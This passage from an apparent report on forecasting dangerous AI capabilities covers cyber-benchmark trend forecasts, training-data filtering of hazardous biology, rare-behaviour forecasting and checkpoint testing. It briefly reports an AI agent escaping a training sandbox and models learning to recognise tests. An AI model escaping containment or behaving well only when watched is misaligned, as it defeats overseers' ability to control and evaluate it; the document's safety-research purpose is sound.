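Two-step forecasts would have had trouble with the hardest network because GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on it. But a model can score zero on a task of many steps even when it is close to success. Evaluators who recorded progress through the stages of the attack could have warned that success might be near, provided that no stage was completely beyond the model.

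The best example of an advance warning comes from benchmark trends. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast interval for strong performance on Cybench, a computer security benchmark, began in April 2026. Mythos Preview appeared that month, so a large jump in the spring was at the early edge of the range they considered plausible. The forecast used a relevant test and covered agents built from post-trained models. But it applied to the whole industry and did not indicate which training run would produce the jump, and doing well on Cybench is not the same as attacking a network.

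Epoch AI's seven-month figure also gives some idea of the error in simple trend forecasts. A safety team that needed a year to prepare, and timed its start by the trend, would have had five months before the model existed. A team that needed six months would have started after the model existed. One miss does not show how large such errors usually are, and a forecast for another ability could be much further off.

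### Removing knowledge from the training data

A developer can also change what a model will know by leaving text out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out biology text that could help someone cause harm. They filtered with a list of suspicious terms and a trained classifier, which took less than 1 percent as much compute as training. The filtered models knew far less about the hazardous subjects, but the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

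Average loss on general text can't reveal this difference between the filtered and unfiltered models because it can't reveal rare skills. A limit based on compute or general loss would apply equally to both, even though the unfiltered model is much more dangerous in this respect.

Filtering therefore supports a modest forecast, made before a training run, that a model will lack specific knowledge. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of hazardous text, far more than earlier safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

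But the models could still use hazardous information when given it, for instance through a search tool. A much larger model might also work out some of the missing facts from ordinary science, which these experiments on small models couldn't test. Cyber ability would be harder to filter out than specialised biology, because much of it presumably comes from understanding code in general, and removing every text that teaches how software works would also make a model bad at programming.

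### Forecasting rare behaviours

A model that behaves well in a thousand tests may still do something dangerous when millions of people use it. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict such cases from a much smaller number of queries. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds to it with a particular unwanted behaviour. Then they examine how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add more queries. The pattern they use can be written as

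−ln p_max = A / n^α

where n is the number of queries, p_max is the highest elicitation probability to expect among them, and A and α are fitted constants. The form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate, for example, the worst flood in a century from shorter records.

Suppose the highest probability that any one query triggers the behaviour, p_max, is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −ln p_max by two thirds, so the formula predicts a p_max of about 0.2 percent among 10,000 queries, 1.7 percent among 100,000 and 6.5 percent among a million. A small test would probably never show the behaviour, but at least one query in a large deployment would trigger it fairly often.

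Jones and colleagues could forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Researchers can apply the method to specific behaviours in post-trained models and measure its error by testing more queries. But it needs a finished model, so it can provide a warning before deployment but not before training. It also assumes that later queries resemble the ones in the test, and attackers searching for a weakness may find queries that no ordinary sample would contain.

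### Testing during and after training

Frequent testing during training can make an advance forecast less necessary. A developer can save copies of the model, give each a short round of post-training, and test it for dangerous abilities. If the results look worrying, the developer can stop the run or improve security before continuing. Forecasting also becomes easier once a run has started, because the forecaster can extrapolate from its early results instead of from other models. Even a dangerous finished model does the public little harm if it stays under secure control.

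This approach avoids the hardest step, predicting an ability that no model has yet shown. Because the tests use the model itself, they also account for post-training and changes in the data. For a developer that has strict security and is really willing to stop, this approach is probably more reliable than any current forecast from loss.

The protection begins only after the ability exists, though, and testing can itself be dangerous. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. A forecast might have given the company a reason to strengthen the sandbox beforehand.

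Tests can also miss what a model will be able to do later. A short round of post-training may not bring out an ability that a year of further work would, and a better harness can improve a model after its release. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising tests, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

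Tests shortly before a model's release may come too late for people outside the company to prepare. A developer can keep a model private for a few extra weeks, but a hospital or power company may need many months to replace vulnerable software. If a competitor is close to the same ability, one developer's delay won't give them enough time. An early forecast that could be wrong by seven months may therefore be more useful to them than an accurate test result just before release.
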